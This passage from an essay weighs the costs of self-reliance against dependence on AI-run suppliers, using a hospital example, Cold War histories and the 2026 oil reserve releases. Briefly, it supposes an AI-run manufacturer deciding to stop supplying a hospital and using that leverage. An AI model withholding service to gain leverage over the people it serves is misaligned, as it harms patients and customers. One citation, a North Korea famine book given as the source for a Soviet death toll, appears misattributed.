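cost multiplies by 1 − s + sA

With moderate substitution (an elasticity of 1), the hospital uses less of an input as it becomes more expensive, so that the input's share of its costs stays at s. A 1 percent rise in the price of outside inputs then adds about s percent to total costs. The next 1 percent adds s percent of the new total, and so on until the price has risen A-fold. These steps compound to:

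cost multiplies by A^s

Suppose a hospital spends $100 million a year and treats 1,000 seriously ill patients. It spends 30 percent of its budget on drugs, electricity, software and deliveries. The table shows what would happen if the hospital, or people working for it, had to produce all of these.

| Productivity gap | Cost multiplies by (moderate substitution) | Patients treated on the same budget | Cost multiplies by (fixed proportions) | Patients treated on the same budget |
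|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 812 | 1.3 | 769 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 501 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 251 | 30.7 | 33 |

At a gap of 2, the hospital loses about a fifth of its patients' care whether or not it can adapt. At a gap of 100, it can treat a quarter of its patients if it adapts and almost none if it doesn't.

The gap between the hospital's own production cost and the supplier's price also limits what a sole supplier can charge. If the hospital can make a drug for twice the supplier's price, the supplier can only about double its price before the hospital is better off making the drug itself. If making the drug would cost the hospital 100 times the supplier's price, the supplier could raise its price almost a hundredfold. So a supplier that becomes more efficient and passes on the savings also gains room to raise its price again later.

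### Poorer than before, or only poorer than possible?

These figures compare a self-reliant hospital with one that buys from the best suppliers, so they don't show that the self-reliant hospital would be worse off than hospitals are now. If an outside firm learns to make a drug for a hundredth of the price, the hospital's own method still costs what it did before.

The trade formula gives the same result for a country. In the models behind it, if foreign goods become half as expensive and ε is 5, spending on imports relative to home goods grows 2⁵ = 32 times. The American import share would rise from 8 to 74 percent, and the loss from autarky from 1.7 to 23 percent. If foreign goods became ten times cheaper, the loss would be 84 percent. The loss grows because income with trade rises while income without trade stays the same. If today's income is 100, income with trade is 100, 128 or 603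 in the three cases, and income without trade is about 98 in all of them.

The thirtyfold increase in the hospital's table depends on how the hospital uses cheaper inputs. Suppose outside suppliers become 100 times more efficient and the hospital carries on treating the same patients in the same way. Its bill for outside inputs falls from $30 million to $300,000, and its total costs fall from $100 million to $70.3 million. Returning to self-reliance would raise total costs to $100 million again, an increase of 42 percent. Costs would multiply by 30.7 only if the hospital had found so many uses for the cheap inputs that they again took 30 percent of its budget, such as giving every patient a drug designed for that patient alone. Without the suppliers it would have to give up such treatments, but it could return to the old ones if its staff still knew how.

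Restrepo gives a formal version of this argument for an economy with AGI, meaning AI that can do all valuable work given enough computing power. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything as people did before, they would earn at least their old wages. A competitive economy would already have put them there if they could produce more there, so average wages outside the zone must be at least as high. Workers as a group therefore could not become poorer, though some could still lose a great deal.

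A region that kept its own hospitals, drug plants and power stations, and ran them as people did in 2025, would still have 2025's standard of care, which most people who have ever lived would have been glad of.

### How the old standard could become unaffordable

The zone needs land and electricity, and must buy them in the same markets as everyone else. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure, and give rare earth minerals as an example of something that no amount of labour or computing can readily replace. They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, although today's economy is already partly automated, so moving from here to full automation could still lower wages.

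Suppose land and energy account for $10 million of the self-reliant hospital's $100 million, including what its drug plant uses. If AI-run firms bid their prices up fivefold, the hospital's costs rise to $140 million, even though it buys nothing from those firms and hasn't changed its methods. Restrepo argues that people own the land and energy, so they also receive the higher prices as income. That would protect a hospital that owned its site and power station, or a government that taxed the landowners, but a hospital that rented both would have to cut its services.

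Staff could become more expensive too. Nurses and chemists who can earn more elsewhere will leave unless the hospital matches the offer, so it may have to pay more for the same work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If staff account for $60 million of a $100 million budget and wages double, the same care costs $160 million. The public can afford that if everyone's wages have doubled, because a hospital that receives a fixed share of people's incomes would then have $200 million. The hospital would struggle to cover the cost if only a few scarce skills had become more valuable, or if most of the new income went to owners of computing power whom the government couldn't tax.

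The cost of rising expectations is harder to estimate. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they want to spend more of their income on things like healthcare and education. People also care about how they compare with others. Suppose a self-reliant hospital cures 60 percent of patients with a certain cancer, as it always has, while a hospital supplied by AI-run firms cures 95 percent. Patients who can choose will go to the other hospital, and their funding may go with them. If a third of all patients leave and half of the self-reliant hospital's costs are fixed, its cost per remaining patient rises by 25 percent. It would then have trouble maintaining even its old standard.

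Voters may not tolerate much sacrifice. The House of Representatives approved Jefferson's embargo by 82 votes to 45. Fourteen months later, 33 members voted to keep it and 82 voted against, though the loss was only about 5 percent of income. Cost wasn't the only reason, since the embargo had also failed to change British policy. People might be more patient with a policy that visibly protected their hospitals.

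Some goods can't be made at home at any price, so the productivity gap for them is effectively infinite. Nearly half of American imports before the embargo were goods like sugar, coffee, tea, spices and wine, which East Coast producers could not easily start making. In Japan, woollen cloth and muskets made up about a fifth of imports but almost two-thirds of the estimated gain from trade, because Japan had no sheep and its gunmaking had stagnated for two centuries. The two-thirds share is uncertain because Bernhofen and Brown had to rely on the high prices of the small amounts that foreign merchants brought in before 1859.

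The Japanese had managed without wool, and people who go without a product they have never had are no worse off than before. Medicine is different when existing drugs stop working. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, so a hospital that could make only the antibiotics of 2025 would cure fewer infections each decade. A new epidemic could have the same effect in a month. If AI-run firms were the only ones able to design replacement drugs, a self-reliant hospital would provide worse care than people once had, however much money it spent.

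### Making only the essentials

A hospital doesn't have to choose between buying everything and making everything. If it makes its own supply of inputs that account for a share h of its costs, and needs them in fixed proportions, then:

cost multiplies by 1 + h(A − 1)

Suppose 2 percent of the hospital's costs go to inputs that patients would die without, such as anaesthetics, oxygen and a few antibiotics. The hospital could make all of these itself, or make a fifth of what it needs and buy the rest.

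| What the hospital makes | Gap of 2 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside inputs (30% of costs) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 30.7 |
| All essentials (2%) | 1.02 | 1.18 | 2.98 |
| A fifth of the essentials (0.4%) | 1.004 | 1.04 | 1.40 |

At a gap of 10, making every essential adds 18 percent to costs, which a determined government could probably afford. At a gap of 100, it nearly triples costs. Making a fifth of the essentials is far cheaper and keeps some staff practiced, but if outside supplies were cut off, the hospital would have to ration what it made while it tried to expand production.

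Ossa finds that, on average, about 10 percent of industries account for roughly 90 percent of a country's gains from trade (measured in logarithms). A country could therefore become self-reliant in most industries at little cost, but those are the industries where losing a supplier does the least harm. The products a country most wants to secure are often the ones it is worst at making.

The hospital's essentials might be an exception, because vital products aren't always hard to make. AI-run suppliers would probably have the largest cost advantage where most of the cost is thinking, as in designing drugs or writing software. Their advantage should be smaller for oxygen, saline or an old antibiotic, where equipment, energy and raw materials account for more of the cost. This is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet, but it suggests that the hospital should make simple physical products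 and buy complicated ones. It could also keep an old version of its records software, which would cost almost nothing to copy, though someone would have to keep fixing its security flaws.

Home production can also be less independent than it looks. Imports make up about 8 percent of American spending, or 11.4 percent when Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare include the foreign work that goes into American products, such as German transmissions in cars built in the United States. A hospital's drug plant might likewise buy its chemicals, pumps and control software from AI-run firms. The hospital would no longer depend on the drug manufacturer, but it would depend on the chemical company unless it made the chemicals too.

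Each further step toward self-reliance tends to cost more than the last. In Fally and Sayre's simulations, restricting trade does much more damage when a country is already close to autarky, because it is then giving up the inputs it is least able to replace. Governments have sometimes continued anyway, as East Germany did with computer chips and North Korea with food. A hospital group could stop much earlier, when making one more input itself would deprive more patients of treatment than a cutoff of that input probably would.

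## What have attempts at national self-reliance cost?

East Germany kept making its own computer chips, and North Korea kept trying to grow its own food, long after these efforts had become ruinously expensive. Both countries, and the Soviet Union they were originally modeled on, always depended on foreign machines, fuel or grain, so their histories show the cost of partial self-reliance.

### Imported factories and imported grain

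American companies designed many of the factories meant to end the Soviet Union's dependence on foreign industry. Around 1930, Albert Kahn's Detroit firm designed the tractor plant at Stalingrad, Cleveland engineers designed the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, and Ford provided designs and training for a car plant at Gorky. The government paid for much of this by exporting grain, and it kept exporting during the famine of 1932 to 1934. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) puts the death toll at seven to eight million.

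By the 1970s the Soviet Union was buying grain abroad. In 1972 it bought more than a quarter of that year's American wheat crop, and in the 1980s it was one of the world's largest grain importers.

The Soviet Union also gave up designing its own mainstream computers. In December 1967 the government decided to copy System/360, a family of computers that the American company IBM had announced in 1964. Soviet computers came in many incompatible designs and had little software, whereas a copy of System/360 could run programs that IBM's customers had spent years writing. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computer, opposed the plan. The Soviet Union's allies joined in 1969. The programme eventually employed about 300,000 people in seven countries and significantly narrowed the gap with the West, according to Dale's *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review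 of three books on East German technology. But by the time the first copies were ready, IBM was selling the next generation.

North Korea started with factories that Japan had built when it ruled Korea. After the Korean War, its allies rebuilt these and added many more. *Success and Failure of North Korean Development Strategy* (Nakagawa, 2020) lists Soviet steel and power plants, a Czechoslovak machine-tool works, an East German diesel-engine factory and a Romanian aspirin factory. The official newspaper valued the grants at about $550 million, and Soviet economists later gave a higher figure. In 1960 the Soviet Union cancelled 760 million rubles of debt, and it repeatedly postponed repayment of the rest.

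In 1983 North Korea boasted that it was 98 percent self-sufficient in machinery and 70 percent in raw materials and fuel. But a country that can't run its machines without imported fuel is still very dependent on other countries.

### East Germany's chips

East Germany, a country of about 16 million people, earned Western currency by exporting machine tools, which had a good reputation. In the mid-1970s Japanese companies began selling tools with computerized controls, and customers soon insisted on these controls, which required microprocessors. According to *Wirtschaft der DDR*, a German history of the country's economy, the ruling party launched its microelectronics programme in June 1977 because it was worried about these exports, not because it had delusions of grandeur. *On the way to world class* (Marotz 2014) recounts that the party's leaders had learned that year that the country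 was up to nine years behind the world's best.

The East Germans knew their country was too small to develop the whole technology alone, so they hoped to share the work with the Soviet Union and buy licences from Western firms. But the Soviet military kept its technology secret even from East Germany, and Western governments tightened COCOM, their joint embargo on high technology. East Germany ended up making 50 to 83 percent of the electronic components it needed, while West Germany made only 20 to 30 percent of its own.

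Dale gives two comparisons of cost. The figures for the smaller chip come from Olaf Klenke's 2001 history of the programme, and those for the larger one from a 1991 book by Peter Christ and Ralf Neubauer. (Dale's essay calls the smaller one a "40 KB" chip, apparently a slip for 64.)

| Memory chip | East German cost | World price | Ratio if the two marks were equal | Ratio at four East German marks to one West German |
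|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-kilobit | 40 marks | DM 1–1.50 | 27–40 | 7–10 |
| 256-kilobit | 538 marks | about DM 4 | 135 | 34 |

The official exchange rate was one to one, but Stokes (2000), in *Constructing Socialism*, says that an East German mark was really worth a quarter of a West German one, or perhaps much less. The last column is therefore more realistic, though its figures may still be too high. *Wirtschaft der DDR* says that the 256-kilobit chip cost 15 times the international average. That figure may use another exchange rate, or compare East German costs with costs elsewhere, whereas Dale's figures compare an East German cost with a world price. The exact size of the gap is unknown, but if the same exchange rate applies to both chips, the gap was three to five times larger for the newer one.

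Small production runs were a major reason for the high cost. A factory had to make about 120 million of the 256-kilobit chips to be economical, and East Germany made half a million. For example, if developing a chip and equipping the factory costs $120 million, that adds $1 to the cost of each chip in a run of 120 million, and $240 in a run of half a million.

Keeping up also took more and more work. Stokes notes that Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, took nine person-months to develop, and that its first 32-bit processor, in 1981, took 100 person-years, about 130 times as much. A large company could pay for this out of growing sales, but East Germany had to take the engineers from other work. It spent about 20 billion marks on microelectronics research between 1981 and 1988, and in 1986 it began an even more ambitious programme.

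This effort kept the lag from growing much but did little to close it. East German semiconductor production rose almost 800 percent in eight years, but in the 1980s the country's share of the world microelectronics market halved, to 0.4 percent. By one estimate that Dale cites, the country remained four or five years behind West Germany and seven or eight behind the United States. *Wirtschaft der DDR* puts the lag in 1989 at four years for components, seven for computers and thirteen for telecommunications equipment. The engineers could see this themselves, and a set of East German lecture slides from 1987, described in the online catalogue museum-digital, showed no sign of the country catching up in memory chips.

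On September 12, 1988, engineers presented East Germany's first one-megabit memory chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Marotz says each chip would have cost about 100 times as much as the Japanese company Toshiba's, which had been in mass production for two years. Stokes suspects that the sample Honecker took to Moscow that autumn had actually come from the West. East Germany had made only about 50,000 of its own chips when it ceased to exist in 1990.

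A lag of a given number of years also matters more when the leaders are improving faster. In the 1980s the capacity of the best memory chips grew about fourfold every three years, so a country six years behind made chips with a sixteenth of the capacity. If AI-run suppliers improved their products fourfold every year, a buyer six years behind would use products about 4,000 times worse. That rate is only an illustration, but faster improvement could widen the productivity gap, and so raise the cost of self-reliance, even for a buyer who stayed six years behind.

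### Was the embargo to blame, or the planning?

Western companies and middlemen charged East Germany extra for breaking the embargo. Stokes found a report by the Stasi, the East German secret police, on the markups for computers from the American company DEC. The markups were 3 to 8 percent for goods that needed only an export licence, 30 percent for embargoed goods, and up to 100 percent for the most restricted. Even at double the list price, smuggling was far cheaper than making a chip for 15 times the international cost.

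But the country couldn't smuggle everything it needed. The sellers offered no maintenance contracts or reliable spare parts. The West German company Siemens, by contrast, caught up partly by buying licences openly. In January 1989 the Stasi reported that production of the megabit chip was in danger because an essential machine, bought secretly in the United States, was stuck in Argentina. The plane carrying it hadn't received permission to take off.

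Central planning also did a lot of damage. A report from the late 1970s put the cost of East German microelectronic devices at five to ten times international levels, before the Reagan administration tightened the embargo. Chip makers had weak links with the factories that used their chips, and planners rewarded quantity over novelty. In 1985, after years of abandoned plans, a ministry ordered the computer maker Robotron to copy a DEC machine exactly. Robotron's engineers objected that the design would be ten years old by the time they could produce it. They had the copy ready in 1987, but Robotron was still using DEC originals, which officials forbade a television crew to film.

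Klenke argues that planning alone can't explain why the planned economies fell behind, because they had grown quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. In Klenke's view, they fell behind when Western companies began to spread production and research across many countries and the Soviet bloc could not join in. The two causes are hard to separate, because state control of trade and currency also made it harder to join in.

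Comparing East and West Germany doesn't settle how much self-reliance cost, since the East also lost far more because of the war. Stokes estimates that the Soviet zone lost at least a third of its industrial capacity to Soviet dismantling, while West Germany received American aid. Dale cites estimates that East German productivity was already half the West German level in 1950. *Wirtschaft der DDR* puts it at 52 percent for industry in 1983. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that East German industry as a whole roughly kept pace with West German industry after a bad start. The enormous cost gaps were in products like chips, which depend on huge sales and were improving fastest.

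Stokes thinks East Germany should have made simpler electronics, used them more widely, and left the most advanced chips to richer countries. Dale is less sure, because advanced chips were needed both for modern weapons and for the machine tools East Germany exported to pay for imports.

Having a guaranteed customer also hurt East German industry. Dale cites the historian Joachim Radkau, who thought the Soviet Union hurt it most by buying outdated machines that nobody in the West would have wanted. A group of hospitals that promised to buy from a human-run drug maker could harm it in the same way, unless the contract required the drug maker to keep improving.

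Some of the money had lasting benefits. *Made in GDR* (Park, 2019) traces today's cluster of technology companies around Dresden to a decision the East German leadership made in 1986. Workers trained in East Germany kept their skills after the country ceased to exist.

### How North Korea ran out of food

North Korea is mountainous and cold, and less than a fifth of its land is suitable for crops. The government nevertheless tried to grow all the country's food, for military and ideological reasons that Haggard and Noland trace to the division of Korea. To get enough from so little land, farms planted crops densely and used very large amounts of chemical fertilizer. Electric pumps lifted water to many fields.

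This replaced imported food with imported energy. Fertilizer plants used coal, oil and electricity. Tractors ran on diesel, and the trains that delivered the fertilizer needed power. The coal mines that supplied the power stations also needed electricity and spare parts.

The Soviet Union had supplied North Korea with oil and equipment on easy terms, but around 1991 it began asking for payment in hard currency, and then it broke up. By 1993, North Korea's imports from Russia were about a tenth of what they had been in the late 1980s. China sold North Korea more food and fuel for a while, then cut its grain shipments in 1994.

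Losses compounded from one stage to the next. If mines produce 70 percent of their usual coal, fertilizer plants turn that coal into only 70 percent of the fertilizer it should yield, and railways deliver 70 percent of that fertilizer, the fields receive 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of their usual supply.

Most city dwellers in North Korea got their food from the state's Public Distribution System, because the government had suppressed private trade in grain. Officials cut rations as harvests fell, and in 1991 they told people to eat only two meals a day. Floods in the summer of 1995 then destroyed crops and stored grain. The distribution system largely collapsed, and people in the cities had no legal market where they could buy food.

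Haggard and Noland estimate that North Korea's famine killed between 600,000 and one million people by 1998, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. Some aid groups estimated two million or more, partly because they extrapolated to the whole country from the accounts of refugees, who came mostly from the worst-hit region. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek later used census data to estimate 240,000 to 420,000 deaths. North Korea has never allowed research that could settle the question.

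North Korea's government blamed the famine on floods, hostile foreign powers and, indirectly, the loss of its trading partners. Haggard and Noland reply that food production had been falling well before 1995, and that the loss of Soviet support was clearly permanent, so the government had time to respond. They think the government should have earned or saved enough foreign currency to import food.

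It seems North Korea could have imported more food in the mid-1990s, though not easily. A million tonnes of maize, enough to feed about six million people for a year, cost roughly $150 million before shipping. The country's exports were worth less than $1 billion a year, and few banks would lend to it because it had stopped paying its Western debts in the 1970s. But it was also supporting an army of about a million. Haggard and Noland estimate that when foreign aid arrived, 30 percent or more was sold on the market or went to soldiers, officials and other people it was not meant for.

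Central planning had caused shortages in North Korea long before the Soviet Union collapsed. Lee (1997), in *The Road to the Market in North Korea*, dates chronic shortages and bottlenecks to the first seven-year plan, which began in 1961. In 1964 Kim Il-sung, the country's founder, ordered a plan that covered more than 100,000 products. Self-reliance made the problem worse, Nakagawa explains, because factories had to use local materials even when imports were cheaper. This raised the cost of the machines and fertilizer they sold to farms and left the country with fewer goods it could export at a profit.

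### What comparisons can show

South Korea was about as poor as North Korea in the 1960s, and its central bank now estimates that its average income is about 30 times higher than the North's. South Korea is also much less self-reliant in food. It grows only about a fifth of the grain it uses, including animal feed, and pays for the rest with exports.

But North and South Korea differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what self-reliance cost. The South had private firms, American aid, and access to American and Japanese customers. The North had central planning, a much heavier military burden and an American embargo. United Nations sanctions began only in 2006, so they can explain some of the North's poverty today but not the famine of the 1990s.

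Cuba is a better comparison for the famine. It too had a planned economy, was under an American embargo, and lost Soviet support at about the same time. Its imports fell by roughly three-quarters and its output by about a third. Cubans went hungry, and tens of thousands developed a nerve disease linked to poor diet, but there was no mass starvation. The government rationed food, encouraged tourism, and in 1994 let farmers sell part of their crops at market prices. Vietnam also lost Soviet aid, but it had already returned control of much of the land to farming families, and in 1989 it became a major rice exporter.

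Cuba and North Korea are not perfectly comparable, because Cuba can grow food all year round and many Cubans received money from relatives in the United States. Still, losing a vital supplier evidently does not have to end in famine. The outcome also depended on how quickly the government let people find other ways to get food, and North Korea punished many who tried. A hospital should therefore decide before a cutoff which rules its staff may break to find supplies elsewhere.

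### China's chips

China has done much better than East Germany at making chips under an embargo. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Netherlands had already withheld from China the most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Yet in August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, had been mass-producing chips of that class since 2018.

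SMIC used older ASML machines to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable chips, and that its share of usable chips was less than a third of TSMC's. Government support may have kept SMIC's price below the true cost, but even a 50 percent premium is far smaller than East Germany's.

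Huawei can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 AI chips could do about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's leading system, which had 72. The Huawei system used about 3.9 times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much for the same amount of computing. China can accept the extra electricity use because it has plenty of power.

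Making enough chips was harder. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The research firm TechInsights later took apart some of Huawei's AI chips and found parts from TSMC and memory from South Korea. China also still relied on foreign equipment, and provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. It imported over $380 billion worth of chips that year, though many were re-exported in phones and computers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

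China's results don't prove that self-reliance has become cheap. China has about 90 times as many people as East Germany had, its chipmakers compete with each other, and its electronics companies sell all over the world. It also bought foreign machines for decades before the export controls, and kept buying those that remained legal. The only one of these advantages open to a hospital group is buying equipment while suppliers are still willing to sell.

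### What did these countries gain politically?

The Soviet Union became able to arm itself. American supplies helped a great deal, but Soviet factories made most of the weapons it used to defeat Germany. It kept its independence in food by having several suppliers. When President Carter stopped a sale of 17 million tonnes of grain in 1980 to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet Union bought much of what it needed from Argentina and other countries and kept its troops in Afghanistan.

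East Germany gained very little from making its own chips. It relied on Soviet oil and troops throughout, and by the early 1980s it was badly in debt to the West. West Germany guaranteed two large bank loans to East Germany in 1983 and 1984, and around the same time East Germany removed the automatic guns from their shared border. Making chips did not spare it from such concessions, and may have added to the debts that forced them.

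North Korea's rulers gained the most independence, but their policy also did the most harm. They refused reforms that their allies adopted, built nuclear weapons, and have kept power in one family since the 1940s. But the country still needed foreign help. Haggard and Noland estimate that in the 2000s it got about a third of its foreign revenue from aid. Only the government gained independence, while the people who went hungry for it could neither change the policy nor legally leave. Likewise, if a government made hospitals self-reliant by deciding what they could buy, the staff would be under the government's control instead of their suppliers'.

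China's chip programme has already allowed it to turn down a supplier. After the United States agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling a weakened AI chip to China, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Huawei's chips were still in short supply and worse than Nvidia's best, but China could manage without the weakened chip.

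## What can reserves, standby capacity and resilience rules protect?

Most countries that worry about a supplier cutting them off prepare to manage without it for a while rather than try to make everything themselves, which would cost much more.

A stock of goods is available at once, but it runs out. A hospital with six months' supply of an anaesthetic can operate normally for six months after the manufacturer stops delivering. A stock can also help when a product turns out to be defective. In 2008, for example, a large store of older, clean heparin might have let the FDA widen its recall sooner.

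Warm standby means keeping spare capacity staffed and running at a low level so that it can take over quickly. A small plant that normally makes a tenth of the hospital's anaesthetic might need three months to expand enough to make all of it. The plant would not help in the first few weeks, but it could then keep producing for as long as its own suppliers deliver.

Governments can also require buyers to prepare, for example by making banks plan how they would leave a software supplier. Such rules are useful because managers are tempted to put off preparation, which costs money every year and may not pay off for decades.

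### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The largest test of reserves so far began on February 28, 2026, when war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel. Until then, about 20 million barrels of oil a day had left the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), the flow averaged 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May, a drop of 17.3 million barrels a day.

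The agency's figures allow a rough estimate of what made up for the lost oil that spring.

| What made up for the lost oil | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Lower demand than the agency had forecast | 5.8 |
| Oil taken out of storage, including emergency reserves | 3.8 |
| A surplus that would otherwise have gone into storage | 3.7 |
| Other routes and other producers | 4.0 |
| Total | 17.3 |

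The estimate is rough because the figures cover slightly different periods and the 4.0 is the remainder after counting the other items. But it is plausible, given how much other exports rose. By early June, Saudi Arabia had raised its exports from the Red Sea port of Yanbu, which it supplies by pipeline, from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million. American exports of crude oil and fuels reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier.

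Lower demand contributed the most, though some of the drop reflected hardship. The effects were worst in Asia, and the shortages included the gas that many people cook with.

On March 11 the IEA's 32 member countries agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the most they had ever released. How long that lasts depends on how fast they release it:

400 million barrels ÷ 20 million a day = 20 days

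400 million barrels ÷ 2.5 million a day = 160 days

The first figure is the normal flow through the strait, and the second is the rate at which members were releasing oil in May. That rate replaced only about a seventh of the lost flow. The release later slowed. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October, an average of 1.5 million a day since the decision. They planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

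The reserves did not prevent a price shock. The main North Sea oil price reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than twice its prewar level. It then fell as people used less oil and hopes of a peace deal grew. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in mid-June, but it soon collapsed. The strait effectively closed again in early July, and the price rose to $105 on July 23. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August found that world oil stocks had shrunk by 410 million barrels since the war began.

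By late 2026 the immediate danger of running out had passed, though the war had not ended. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, about 80 percent of the prewar amount, according to Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). About two-thirds of it went through the strait in tankers that sailed at night with their tracking systems off, along a route that American forces protected. Analysts told the news agency that this was too expensive and dangerous to last. Twenty-six seafarers had died since the war began. The IEA nevertheless expected supply to exceed demand in the fourth quarter, and on December 2, after mines had hit five tankers in two days, oil still cost only about $96 a barrel.

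Diesel was harder to replace than crude oil. Occhino (2026), in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, reports that diesel reached record prices in many markets because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted shipping. The IEA's members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public reserves in October, but only a little over 200 million were diesel. A country with plenty of crude can still run short of diesel if too few refineries are working.

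The Hormuz episode is encouraging about disruptions caused by accidents and wars, but less so about a supplier that doesn't want to sell. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates worked hard to get oil past the blockade because they wanted to keep their customers. An AI-run manufacturer that had decided to stop supplying a hospital would not look for another way to deliver.

### How long does a reserve need to last?

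A reserve fully protects a buyer's control only if it lasts until the buyer can replace the supplier, because otherwise the supplier can wait for the reserve to run out.

The buyer can make a reserve last longer by using less and by getting some of the goods elsewhere:

days the reserve lasts = days of normal use in stock ÷ (share of normal use still needed − share still arriving)

Suppose a hospital has 180 days' supply of an anaesthetic and needs 300 days to get a new manufacturer into production. It can cut its use to 80 percent of normal by postponing less urgent operations. If another supplier can provide 30 percent of normal use, the stock has to cover only 50 percent and lasts 180 ÷ 0.5 = 360 days, which is long enough. If nobody else can provide any, the stock lasts 180 ÷ 0.8 = 225 days, and the hospital will have no anaesthetic for the last 75 days.

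A reserve too short to cover all 300 days still reduces the supplier's leverage. If each day without the drug costs the hospital $500,000, a hospital with no stock would lose $150 million over the 300 days and would pay almost that much to avoid a cutoff. With a stock that lasts 225 days, it would lose $37.5 million, so the manufacturer could still demand a lot, but only a quarter as much.

The calculation assumes that the hospital starts looking for a new manufacturer on the first day. If it first spends 100 days hoping the dispute will end, it needs 400 days of stock. It should also allow for error in its estimate, since even the Fogbank restart ran a year late.

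The oil reserves of 2026 only had to last the months it took exporters to find ways around the blockade. They were too small to last until importers could do without Gulf oil. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) describes an IEA scenario in which the danger to shipping continues for years. In that scenario, the world's need for oil from the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035.

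Warm standby shortens the time a stock has to cover. Restarting production of the Stinger missile was expected to take about four years. No hospital could cover a gap that long with a drug that expires after two years, but if a standby plant could take over in six months, a six-month stock would be enough.

### What standing reserves cost

Switzerland requires private companies that import certain essential goods to keep a set amount in reserve, according to the *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023) by FONES, the federal office responsible for the country's supplies. The companies own these reserves and regularly sell the oldest goods through their normal sales channels, so little should go to waste. The government sends inspectors to check the stocks and guarantees the loans that pay for them.

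Switzerland's fuel stocks cover four and a half months of normal use. FONES's *Range of compulsory stocks* lists five to six months for drugs against common infections, four for vaccines and three for strong painkillers. The country has nowhere to store large amounts of natural gas, so it stores heating oil for boilers that can burn either fuel.

Switzerland's emergency stockpiling system costs each resident about 13 francs a year, according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's emergency stocks*. A government proposal to store more grain would cost another 17 million francs a year, or roughly 2 francs per resident, plus a one-time 84 million. The organization representing the stockholding companies rejected the proposal, according to The Swiss Times' *Criticism of Worst-Case Scenario for More Grain in Compulsory Storage*.

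Switzerland drew on its medicine reserves 416 times between 2019 and 2022 to fill gaps in supply. The reserves have proved useful for ordinary shortages, which other manufacturers can usually end within months, but they would last only a fraction of the time it takes to build a new drug factory.

Finland relies more on a public body, the National Emergency Supply Agency, which it set up in 1993. The agency owns stocks of fuel and grain and plans for emergencies with companies in each industry. A small levy on fuel and electricity pays for the agency, so it doesn't have to compete for money in the annual budget. The levy on electricity has long been 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 65 euro cents a year for a home that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours. Finnish law also requires drug companies and hospitals to hold three to ten months' supply of important medicines.

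The agency could hand out masks from its stores when the pandemic began in 2020, while many countries had none. But it then agreed to pay two little-known sellers about €10 million for more. The first shipment was unfit for hospital use, and the agency's director resigned. Buying during a shortage is risky even for specialists, because they have little time to check the goods and few other sellers to turn to.

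The United States decided in August 2025 to store a six-month supply of the active ingredients for about 26 critical drugs. Ingredients are cheaper than finished medicines and usually keep longer, but the stockpile is useful only if a factory can turn them into doses.

One country's reserve can also cause a shortage in another if factories can't produce more. The European Commission's Critical Medicines Act, proposed in March 2025, would direct EU countries to avoid stock requirements that harm other members. It would also speed up permits for European drug plants and make public buyers consider security of supply as well as price. These measures might create more places to buy from, which a stockpile can't do.

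In 2023 the European Commission agreed to pay vaccine makers to keep production capacity on warm standby, ready to make 325 million doses a year in an emergency. It pays up to €160 million a year, or up to about 49 cents for each dose of annual capacity.

Standby capacity can fail if people don't use it enough. In 2012 the US government began paying Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. A government reviewer warned in 2020 that the factory's staff needed more training. The next year, an ingredient of one COVID vaccine contaminated up to 15 million doses of another there, and a congressional investigation later blamed failures at Emergent for the loss of nearly 400 million doses.

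### Upkeep and refilling

Reserves are easy to neglect because nobody notices until an emergency. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and other medical supplies. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost $5.8 million a year. When COVID arrived, most of the equipment was gone.

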